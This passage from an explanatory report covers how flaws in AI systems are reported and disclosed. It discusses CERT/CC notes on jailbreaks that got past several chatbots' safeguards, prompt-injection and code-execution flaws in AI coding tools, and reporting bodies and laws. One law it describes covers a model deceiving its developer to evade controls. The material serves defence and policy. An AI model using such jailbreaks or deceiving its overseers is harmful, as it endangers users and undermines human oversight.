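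- Finders would use a standard report. It would identify the system, explain how to reproduce the flaw and name the policy that the behaviour violates. If the flaw concerns a model's output, the report would also say how often the bad output appears.
- Developers would offer researchers a safe harbour, open a dedicated reporting channel and consider paying for safety flaws as well as security flaws.
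- A new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to everyone who needs it, including model developers, companies that build on their models, hosting sites and government agencies. The public would learn of the flaw later.

A finder could hardly do the center's job alone. Companies often build another company's model into a product without telling the public, so an outsider cannot list everyone affected. Timing is also difficult, because publishing a flaw once the first company has acted may expose the other companies' customers. Longpre and Appel wanted the center to set the publication delay for sensitive flaws and to handle requests for more time. Companies would use the extra time to add mitigations, so the plan does not depend on a complete fix.

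### Two jailbreaks that worked on many chatbots

CERT/CC, which had coordinated reports about ordinary software for decades, was by then handling some jailbreaks too. Its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (VU#667211, 2025) describes two techniques that each got past the safeguards of several companies' chatbots with almost no change in wording. Both affected ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's chatbot, and one also affected Meta AI. CERT/CC concluded that many popular AI systems had a systemic weakness, although it rated the jailbreaks low in severity.

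Three months earlier, CERT/CC had published the note *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025, VU#733789) about a jailbreak in one company's product. David Kuszmar reported that jailbreak and one of the two shared ones.

| | One vendor (VU#733789) | Many vendors (VU#667211) |
|---|---|---|
| First notice to a vendor | 16 December 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
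| Publication | 30 January 2025 | 25 April 2025 |
| Notice before publication | 45 days | 50 days for five vendors, 38 for Meta, 17 for X |
| Vendor statement in the note | OpenAI | DeepSeek |
| Reported result | OpenAI mitigated the flaw | Unnamed vendors changed their services |

The single-vendor case followed CERT/CC's usual timetable exactly. In the shared case, X, which CERT/CC listed as Grok's vendor, had about a third as much time as the companies notified first. The note lists Microsoft's Copilot as affected but gives no date for CERT/CC's notice to Microsoft.

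#### Who answered

According to CERT/CC's note VU#667211, "various affected vendors" provided statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreaks. But the note reproduces only DeepSeek's statement. CERT/CC recorded that it had received none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or X. A customer of one of those six companies could not tell from the note whether that company's chatbot had been fixed.

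However, the entries may be incomplete. In the earlier note, CERT/CC quotes an OpenAI spokesperson thanking it for the report, but also lists OpenAI as having sent no statement. The blank entries in the later note are therefore weak evidence that the other companies ignored CERT/CC.

The report DeepSeek received included what appeared to be the model's internal parameters and hidden instructions. DeepSeek replied that the model had made these up and that nothing had leaked. It called the technique "a traditional jailbreak attack" rather than a vulnerability in the system's architecture, and promised to keep improving the model's protection.

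DeepSeek may well have been right that nothing leaked, since models often invent such details, but it did not deny the jailbreak in its reply. CERT/CC still recorded DeepSeek's status for that technique as "Not Affected", although the main text of the note listed DeepSeek among the affected products. A reader who checked only the status would have concluded that the product was safe. The form had no option for a vendor that accepted the behaviour but objected to calling it a "vulnerability".

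#### A shared flaw in ordinary code

Vendors also disagree about whether a shared flaw is a vulnerability when it is easier to repair. In July 2026 *Policy Pulse* described GhostApproval, a flaw that the security company Wiz found in six AI programming assistants. A malicious project could mislead the user about which file an assistant was asking permission to change. Amazon and Cursor released patches with CVE numbers, Google released a fix, and Augment and Windsurf were still working on fixes. Anthropic disputed that the behaviour was a vulnerability, though it had added a relevant warning nine days before it received the report.

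That account describes what each company did. GhostApproval was easier to track than the jailbreaks because it was in ordinary code, so each repair had a version number that users could check. A company that retrains its chatbot against a jailbreak often has no comparable number to give users.

### FLARE-AI and the path of one report

Some of the researchers behind the 2025 proposals went on to build a reporting tool, FLARE-AI. They first audited 12 existing reporting systems run by AI companies, government-backed security organisations and incident databases. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *FLARE-AI*).

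The 12 systems had little in common. Their forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields. Only three allowed anonymous reports, and eight shared or coordinated reports with other organisations. Only two included a question about whether the finder had already published the flaw or was about to, although the people who receive reports said they needed this information to decide which reports were urgent. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

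Most forms also asked only for the name of the model, leaving out details that engineers need. A person can use Claude through Anthropic's website, its programming interface or another company's product, and each may have different safeguards.

Suppose that a researcher finds a jailbreak that works on three companies' chatbots. With FLARE-AI, the report would take this path:

1. The researcher answers three questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does, the form directs the researcher to the proper authorities and does not accept the material, because merely possessing it can be a crime.
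2. The researcher fills in six required fields and can add more detail, up to about 30 fields. The form shows only the questions that apply.
3. The software suggests recipients based on the systems named in the report. The researcher can change the list.
4. The software produces a report in a standard format that other programs can read. The researcher can download it without leaving a copy on FLARE-AI's server.
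5. FLARE-AI sends the report to the chosen recipients that have agreed to accept it.

Delivery, the last step, is the least developed. The research paper describes automatic delivery to any of dozens of organisations. But when the tool launched on 1 July 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) described it as a demo that delivered reports to only a few. For the other recipients, it produced a list and a file for the researcher to send. That still saves some work, since Zhu and colleagues estimated that filling in forms to report one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

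CERT/CC is the most important connection, because it can contact companies that have never heard of FLARE-AI. Reports sent there enter VINCE, the online system CERT/CC also uses for ordinary software flaws. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, specialists then review each report and, if they think it warrants action, arrange disclosure among the affected companies. Lauren McIlvenny, who directs threat analysis at the university's Software Engineering Institute, said CERT/CC could also issue CVE numbers and public notes.

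A better reporting form does not ensure that a company will respond, as the shared jailbreaks of 2025 showed. Longpre and colleagues improved FLARE-AI after security researchers tested early versions on flaws they had found, but they had not yet measured whether it led to more reports or faster repairs. They also warned that collecting reports in one place could attract attackers looking for unrepaired flaws. FLARE-AI reduces that risk by not storing reports centrally, but each recipient still has to protect its own copy.

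### Sharing between laboratories

In March 2025, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry body that later published the Jailbreak Rating Framework, signed an agreement to share safety information with one another. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information: flaws in models, including jailbreaks; threats, such as groups trying to gain access to a model; and dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons.

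The agreement removes some of the reasons competitors withhold information from each other. Members may use what they receive only for safety and security, such as testing a model or training it against a known attack. The Forum also designed the agreement to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum had shared vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks by February 2026, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum says this helped companies make their models safer, but it has not published how many flaws were shared or how many repairs followed, so outsiders cannot tell whether members share their worst problems or only those that are convenient to share. In AI Frontiers, Barton-Cooper and Gleave asked for figures on how much companies use the channel.

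The Forum's membership is also narrow. In May 2026 the members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Three of the eight chatbots that CERT/CC named in its 2025 note, DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral's chatbot, came from companies outside that group. Their developers would not have been warned about a jailbreak shared only among members, though the Forum planned to try sharing with other developers.

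### The US government's clearinghouse

On 2 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Treasury to form another kind of shared body within 30 days, an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with other agencies and willing companies (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The clearinghouse would coordinate searches for software vulnerabilities, confirm the results, and help prioritise repairs and distribute patches.

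The White House launched the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. An official told CNN that Gold Eagle would stop organisations from wasting effort on the same vulnerabilities (Gold, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, 2026). It cannot order a company to fix anything. At the launch, the administration had not said which agency would run it from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data (SC Media, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026).

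Before Gold Eagle launched, Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, warned that it might collect information and hold meetings but stall at the harder work of fixing vulnerabilities. In August, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts thought the government had promised too much, but that Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to fix first.

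That month the government also launched software for the clearinghouse. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* explains that the software checks incoming reports, removes duplicates and opens cases in VINCE for those that meet the requirements. Gold Eagle and FLARE-AI therefore both send reports to VINCE.

However, they were built for different problems. Gold Eagle mainly deals with the many ordinary software bugs that AI tools now find. The order refers to software vulnerabilities and patches, but not to jailbreaks or weaknesses in a model's behaviour. An error in the code around a model would fit this scope more easily than a jailbreak with no patch, although nothing in the order forbids the clearinghouse from passing on such a jailbreak.

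### A proposed body for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation that deals with jailbreaks specifically. In the proposal that AI Frontiers published in August 2026, it would have four jobs:

- It would accept reports all year from people whose identity it had checked.
- It would grade every jailbreak against one standard, with help from outside specialists.
- It would notify all affected developers and the relevant governments at the same time, under a limited embargo. It would also help developers share mitigations, such as examples for training classifiers.
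- It would pay finders from a fund supplied by the developers, help them publish after the embargo, and release figures on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long repairs took.

The simultaneous notice would have avoided the uneven timetable of VU#667211. The published figures would let customers compare companies, which neither the Forum's agreement nor CERT/CC's notes allow. But the developers would pay for the rewards and have to cooperate with the grading, so the organisation might find it hard to criticise them. The embargo would last for a "reasonable time to fix" the flaw, which is hard to define when the developer can only make an attack more difficult.

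The most recent public accounts from 2026 give this picture of what each arrangement does:

| Arrangement | Who can report | Who hears about the flaw | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Anyone | Vendors that CERT/CC contacts, then the public | Has published notes on jailbreaks |
| FLARE-AI | Anyone | Organisations that the finder selects | Demo, with delivery to a few organisations (July) |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Member companies | Other members | Sharing in private among six companies (May) |
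| Gold Eagle | People who find software flaws | CERT/CC's VINCE system, if the report qualifies | Screening reports (August) |
| Barton-Cooper and Gleave's organisation | Anyone who passes an identity check | Affected developers and governments, then the public | Proposal (August) |

### What the law requires when there is no fix

All of these arrangements are voluntary. Laws can compel companies to report, but most of the new duties apply only after something has gone wrong. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes incident reporting as a response to a specific event that meets set criteria. The Forum thinks near misses and early warnings usually belong in voluntary channels, because a regulator that receives too many reports may overlook the serious ones. The Forum's members benefit from narrow duties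 because they would have to file the reports, but testers find jailbreaks so often that overload is a real problem.

#### The European Union

The reporting duties in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of software and connected devices, took effect on 11 September 2026. *Policy Pulse* gives the three deadlines as 24 hours, 72 hours and 14 days. Under the law as adopted in 2024, a manufacturer that learns attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability must send a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available. The first two deadlines also apply to severe security incidents.

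A structural flaw that nobody has exploited therefore falls outside these deadlines, however serious it is. For example, the EchoLeak flaw in Copilot would not have started the 24-hour period even if the duties had already applied, because Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

If attackers exploit a flaw that has no patch, the company must still send the first two notices. The 14-day deadline for the final report starts once the company has a mitigation, even without a patch. Until then, the report has no fixed due date.

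The law is poorly suited to jailbreaks. People use them against public chatbots every day, so a company might have to report constantly if each one counted as an exploited vulnerability. A company could avoid this by arguing, as DeepSeek did to CERT/CC, that a jailbreak is a different kind of problem from a vulnerability. The law covers products, so it may not apply to a chatbot offered only as an online service.

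Cattell and colleagues note that the Act does require manufacturers to have a coordinated disclosure process. Someone who finds an unexploited flaw in a covered product should therefore have somewhere to report it, even if the manufacturer does not have to tell a government.

A separate law, the EU's AI Act, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, meaning failures that lead to harm such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The EU's voluntary 2025 code of practice for such models sets deadlines of two to 15 days for the first report, depending on the harm. A jailbreak that a red team finds but nobody uses would not normally count as a serious incident.

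#### California, New York and Illinois

California's law, signed in September 2025, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the events it lists involve actual harm, such as injuries after a developer loses control of a model. However, a developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls in a way that greatly increases the risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to produce such behaviour. Developers could therefore have to report a structural flaw in a model's own conduct before anyone is hurt, but they would not have to report a jailbreak that nobody has used.

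New York's law sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law for AI developers that earn more than $500 million a year. According to *Policy Pulse*, they will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These deadlines again depend on an incident, so discovering a weakness would probably not start them.

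The Illinois law also requires an independent safety audit every year, which *Policy Pulse* describes as the first such requirement in the United States. An audit could uncover a structural flaw that no one has exploited, because audits take place even without an incident. Companies will not have to comply until 1 January 2028.

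## The dispute over publishing a flaw that has no fix

Most of the new reporting duties begin only when someone exploits a flaw, so whoever finds an unexploited one usually has to decide whether to publish it. An embargo normally ends when the vendor releases a patch, so users who read the announcement can install it. If no patch is coming, the embargo has no obvious end. Publishing gives attackers a method that may keep working for years, but silence leaves users unprepared if an attacker finds the flaw independently.

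### How long a secret lasts

The figures in this illustration are invented. Suppose that attackers have a 2% chance each week of finding a secret flaw for themselves. The chance that they have found it after n weeks is:

```
1 − 0.98^n
```

The table also shows a lower and a higher weekly chance:

| Chance each week | After 13 weeks | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 3% | 10% | 27% |
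| 2% | 23% | 65% | 96% |
| 10% | 75% | Over 99% | Almost 100% |

If attackers have a 2% chance each week of learning about a flaw, a 13-week embargo that ends with a patch serves users well, because there is a 77% chance that the patch arrives first. Without a patch, attackers learn about the flaw after 50 weeks on average, and users may not find out until someone attacks them. Publishing on the first day would reveal the flaw to every attacker at once, but it would also warn users.

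### Four positions

#### Publish after a fixed deadline

A fixed deadline prevents the vendor from deciding how long the public stays uninformed. If the embargo lasted until the vendor had a fix, a structural flaw could stay secret indefinitely. With a deadline, the vendor knows how long it has to prepare a mitigation, and customers eventually learn enough to decide whether to keep using the product. The 90-day periods of 2023 and 2024 gave OpenAI and Google time to hinder the reported attacks on their models, although neither company removed the cause.

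The weakness of this position is that publication does not become safe on the 90th day. CERT/CC allows more time for design flaws, and Spectre's embargo lasted 216 days, but in those cases vendors were preparing updates. An extension is harder to justify when nobody knows what the vendor would do with the extra time.

#### Publish the class of flaw and withhold the working details

A company can disconnect its email assistant from the web without knowing the exact wording of an attack. A notice that lists the type of flaw, the affected products and the available protections may therefore give users most of what they need. CERT/CC's notice about gradient descent took roughly this form, though the attacks were already public.

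*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* provides some support from ordinary software. It compares attacks on flaws that were fully disclosed with attacks on flaws whose disclosure was more limited. Full disclosure made a first attack more likely, and attacks spread faster and reached more of the potential targets. The total number of attacks did not change, so limited disclosure delayed attacks but did not prevent them. The delay is valuable when a patch is coming, but for a structural flaw it helps only if users or developers take other precautions in the meantime.

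The effect of full disclosure was also greater when many other flaws became public at the same time. Attackers may choose busy periods because security staff are overstretched. If so, the record number of reports in 2026 is a reason for more caution.

Naming the class of flaw while withholding the details does not keep a technique as simple as many-shot jailbreaking secret, because the name alone reveals how it works. Withholding the details also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a product is affected or whether a vendor's mitigation works.

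#### Keep the details among developers and governments

The case for secrecy is strongest when a flaw could help someone kill large numbers of people. If a jailbreak gets a model to give practical help with a biological weapon, publishing the prompt would do little for the potential victims, who cannot protect themselves by changing a setting. But developers and governments can use the details to update classifiers, look for past misuse or delay a release.

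The main risk is that nobody outside this group can tell whether its members have acted. They may also leave out someone who needs to know, as the companies behind the Spectre embargo left out CERT/CC. Confidentiality terms can then prevent the finder from correcting the omission. Testers can avoid some of this risk by publishing how many jailbreaks they found and how long each took, without revealing the methods.

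The argument for secrecy is much weaker for a flaw that exposes a company's email. Someone has to decide which flaws are dangerous enough to keep secret, and developers have an interest in defining that category broadly.

#### Publish everything once the vendor stops responding

If the vendor stops answering, the finder cannot tell whether anyone is working on the flaw, and users remain exposed without knowing they need to protect themselves. Publication may then be the only way to warn them. Mindgard, an AI security company, made this argument in July 2026 when it published a flaw in the code editor Cursor.

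### The Cursor disclosure

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. When a developer opened a project on Windows, Cursor looked for Git, a program that tracks changes to code, in several places, including the project's own folder. If that folder contained a malicious program with Git's name, Cursor ran it without asking. The attack did not involve the AI model. Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* demonstrates it with a renamed copy of the Windows calculator, which opened repeatedly while the project was open.

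Mindgard reported the flaw on 15 December 2025. Cursor's first substantive reply came a month later, according to The Hacker News' *Cursor Flaw Lets Malicious Cloned Repositories Trigger Windows Code Execution* (2026). Cursor's head of security said an automated system had failed to invite Mindgard to the company's private bounty programme on HackerOne. Mindgard resubmitted the report, and the programme rejected it the next day as out of scope. After Mindgard objected, HackerOne reproduced the flaw and confirmed on 20 January that it had passed the details to Cursor. Mindgard asked for updates in February, March and April but received no answer.

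Mindgard published the details on 14 July, 211 days after its first report. It called full disclosure "the nuclear option", for use only when everything else has failed. It also said that users could protect themselves by opening unfamiliar projects in a disposable virtual machine, and that administrators could stop programs with that name from running in project folders. This advice strengthens the case for publishing, because users could follow it without Cursor's help.

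Mindgard's evidence had gaps. It had last confirmed the flaw on 30 April and told The Hacker News that it had not tested later versions. Its post also gives two counts of the versions Cursor had released in the meantime, more than 70 and more than 197. Mindgard sells security testing for AI products, so it benefits from the attention. But HackerOne had reproduced the flaw, and Cursor did not deny it in its response.

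#### Cursor's side

Cursor replied publicly the next day in *Addressing the recent Mindgard report*. The company said that customers choose which projects to open, so flaws that depend on malicious material already in a project are generally outside its bounty programme. It pointed out that the attack worked only on Windows and only with a file of exactly the right name. Customers who handle untrusted projects could turn on Workspace Trust, a setting that opens unfamiliar folders in a restricted mode. Cursor admitted that it had not told Mindgard its decision in good time.

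This position has some merit, because developers often download code to run it, and an editor cannot make malicious code safe. But developers also open projects to inspect the code before deciding whether to run it. Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* argues that users cannot take responsibility for a decision the software never shows them. It adds that Workspace Trust was off by default, that its restricted mode disabled Cursor's AI features, and that Cursor had not shown that the setting stopped this attack.

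#### Unfixed, but not structural

The flaw turned out to have an ordinary patch. In August, Cursor announced that its editor now checks where Git is installed and refuses to run a copy from the open folder. Developers can still use Git as before. The makers of another tool, Git Credential Manager, had already fixed a similar flaw in 2020.

Cursor went seven months without releasing a fix, then released one within seven weeks of publication. Publicity probably helped, though the company has not said so. But Cursor also fixed a different, privately reported flaw in three days, before closing the report as merely informative (Mascellino, 2026, *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust*).

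Customers also needed to know that the first flaw had been fixed. One user asked Cursor for a public advisory or an entry in its list of changes. In *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry*, Cursor confirmed the fix and accepted the criticism of how it communicated such problems.

Mindgard's disclosure pressured a company that was able to do what its critics asked. A developer with a structural flaw might answer every message and still have no fix, so a vendor's silence is a poor test of when to publish such a flaw. The test is dangerous if the flaw is a jailbreak that helps people make weapons, because publishing it in full would endanger people who had no part in the dispute.

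### What research on ordinary software has found

#### Attacks after publication

In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) used 14 honeypots, decoy computers with no legitimate users, to measure attacks. They chose 328 software flaws at random and counted attempts to exploit them during nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. At any time, a flaw was secret, public without a patch, or public with a patch.

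The size of the effect depends on the method. One method averages the changes in attacks from one period to the next, and the other is a regression that controls for lasting differences between flaws and for changes in the overall level of attacks.

| Method | Effect of publishing without a patch | Effect of patching a public flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average change, as printed | +0.74 | −0.48 |
| Average change, with one sign corrected | About +0.25 | About 0 |
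| Regression | +0.11 | +0.17 |

The figures are attacks per computer per day. The correction is needed because the printed table lists a fall from 2.24 to 0.28 as a rise of 1.96. It removes most of the publishing effect but does not change its direction.

In the regression, patches appear to cause attacks. Arora and colleagues think this is because a patch shows attackers where the flaw is, while many users are slow to install it. The first attack came after 16 days on average when a flaw became public with a patch, compared with 40 days without one. In a further model that accounted for the time since publication and patching, patching an already public flaw reduced attacks overall. Publishing a flaw without a patch produced a burst of attacks that gradually declined.

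Honeypots record attempts against random computers. They do not measure attacks aimed at a particular organisation or how many attacks would have succeeded against real users.

#### How quickly vendors respond

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) found in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* that early disclosure led vendors to release patches sooner.

The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalysed their data and concluded that patches took 35% longer after private disclosure, or 63% longer in a revised model. That conclusion looks mistaken, because the model estimates the rate at which patches appear, so a positive average effect for private disclosure would normally mean faster patches. The model also fitted the data poorly, so it is weak evidence for either side.

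Publishing a working attack is a more drastic step than announcing a flaw. The security company Kenna and the Cyentia Institute studied 473 flaws that attackers had exploited. They found that releasing attack code before a patch gave criminals a head start without making companies feel more urgency to fix the flaw, according to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*.

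#### How far these results apply when repair is impossible

The finding about faster patches applies least to flaws that have no fix. Publicity cannot speed up a patch that nobody knows how to write, though it may get developers to add a new classifier or restrict what an agent can do sooner than they otherwise would.

The 2006 sample included 77 flaws for which the vendor had released no patch. Attackers targeted 24% of them, compared with 14% of the whole sample. Many of those vendors could presumably have written a patch, so the comparison is only a rough guide to structural flaws.

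Attackers may also act much sooner than they did in 2003. They often have to write a program to exploit an ordinary flaw, but anyone can paste a published jailbreak into a chatbot. However, a company that runs its own model can update its safeguards for every user at once, which avoids the slow installation of patches that Arora and colleagues blamed for continuing attacks.

Opponents of publication cite Eric Rescorla's 2004 argument that if software contains so many flaws that finding one barely improves it, the benefit of disclosure may not outweigh the harm. The argument fits individual jailbreaks well, since a developer that blocks one may have hundreds left. It is less convincing for a newly recognised class of attack, because a warning about the class may help people design safer products.

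### What the parties disagree about

#### Whether users can protect themselves

Arora and colleagues use a simple model that helps to separate the two effects of publication. With "protected" in place of "patched", it becomes:

```
successful attacks = attempts × share of systems with the flaw × share of those left unprotected
```

Suppose that every system has the flaw, 10% have some protection, and attackers make 100 attempts, of which 90 succeed. Publication then doubles the number of attempts to 200. If owners respond by adding protection until 70% of systems have it, only 60 attempts succeed. If only 30% have it, 140 succeed. In this invented case, publishing reduces the damage only if more than 55% of systems end up protected.

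Both sides of the dispute may be right about the flaws they have in mind. People who want to publish prompt-injection flaws tend to assume that many owners of AI agents can limit what those agents do, while people who want to keep weapons jailbreaks secret assume that the potential victims can do almost nothing.

Developers have the records to test these assumptions. Microsoft, for example, could count how many organisations stopped Copilot from reading outside messages after EchoLeak became public. A large increase would support warning users early, while little change would suggest that they need safer default settings.

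#### How soon attackers find the flaw unaided

Attackers already know about some secret flaws. In the honeypot study, 37 of the 214 observations of secret flaws showed attacks, on average 253 days before the flaw became public. Some of those may be false matches, because the researchers identified attacks by patterns in network traffic.

The Cursor case also supports a short estimate of how long a flaw stays secret. In June 2026, before Mindgard published, the security company Cymulate reported the same weakness in AI tools from several vendors, including Cursor's command-line program, according to The Hacker News. A second company had found it within six months of Mindgard's report. But this was a familiar type of error, and an unusual jailbreak might stay secret much longer. Criminals may also look for different flaws from those that professional researchers like Cymulate's can find.

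Companies that run their own models could produce better evidence by searching stored conversations for earlier uses of a reported technique. Long embargoes would be hard to defend if these searches often found attackers, while secrecy would look more valuable if they rarely did, though they could miss attackers who disguised the technique. Coordinators such as CERT/CC could also publish how often two finders report the same flaw and how much time passes between their reports.

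#### Whether publicity leads to redesign

Publicizing structural flaws has had mixed results. Vixie's public warning about DNS in 1995 changed little, whereas Kaminsky's attack led vendors to prepare mitigations in 2008, before the attack was made public. Open discussion of prompt injection has produced designs such as CaMeL, but there is little sign that companies have adopted them.

A company has a financial reason to respond. Arora and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Telang and Wattal that found firms lost market value when flaws in their products became public. That pressure may be weaker for a structural flaw, because customers have less reason to leave if every competitor has the same weakness.

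Researchers could test whether publicity leads developers to change their systems by comparing similar flaws, some made public and some kept confidential. They would measure how often, and how soon, developers changed a system's design, default permissions or functions. At present, outsiders can study only the public flaws. A coordinator could release the dates of confidential reports and the changes that followed, without describing the attacks. If confidential reports led to redesign just as often, researchers could no longer justify publishing working details as a way to force change, though users would still need a warning.
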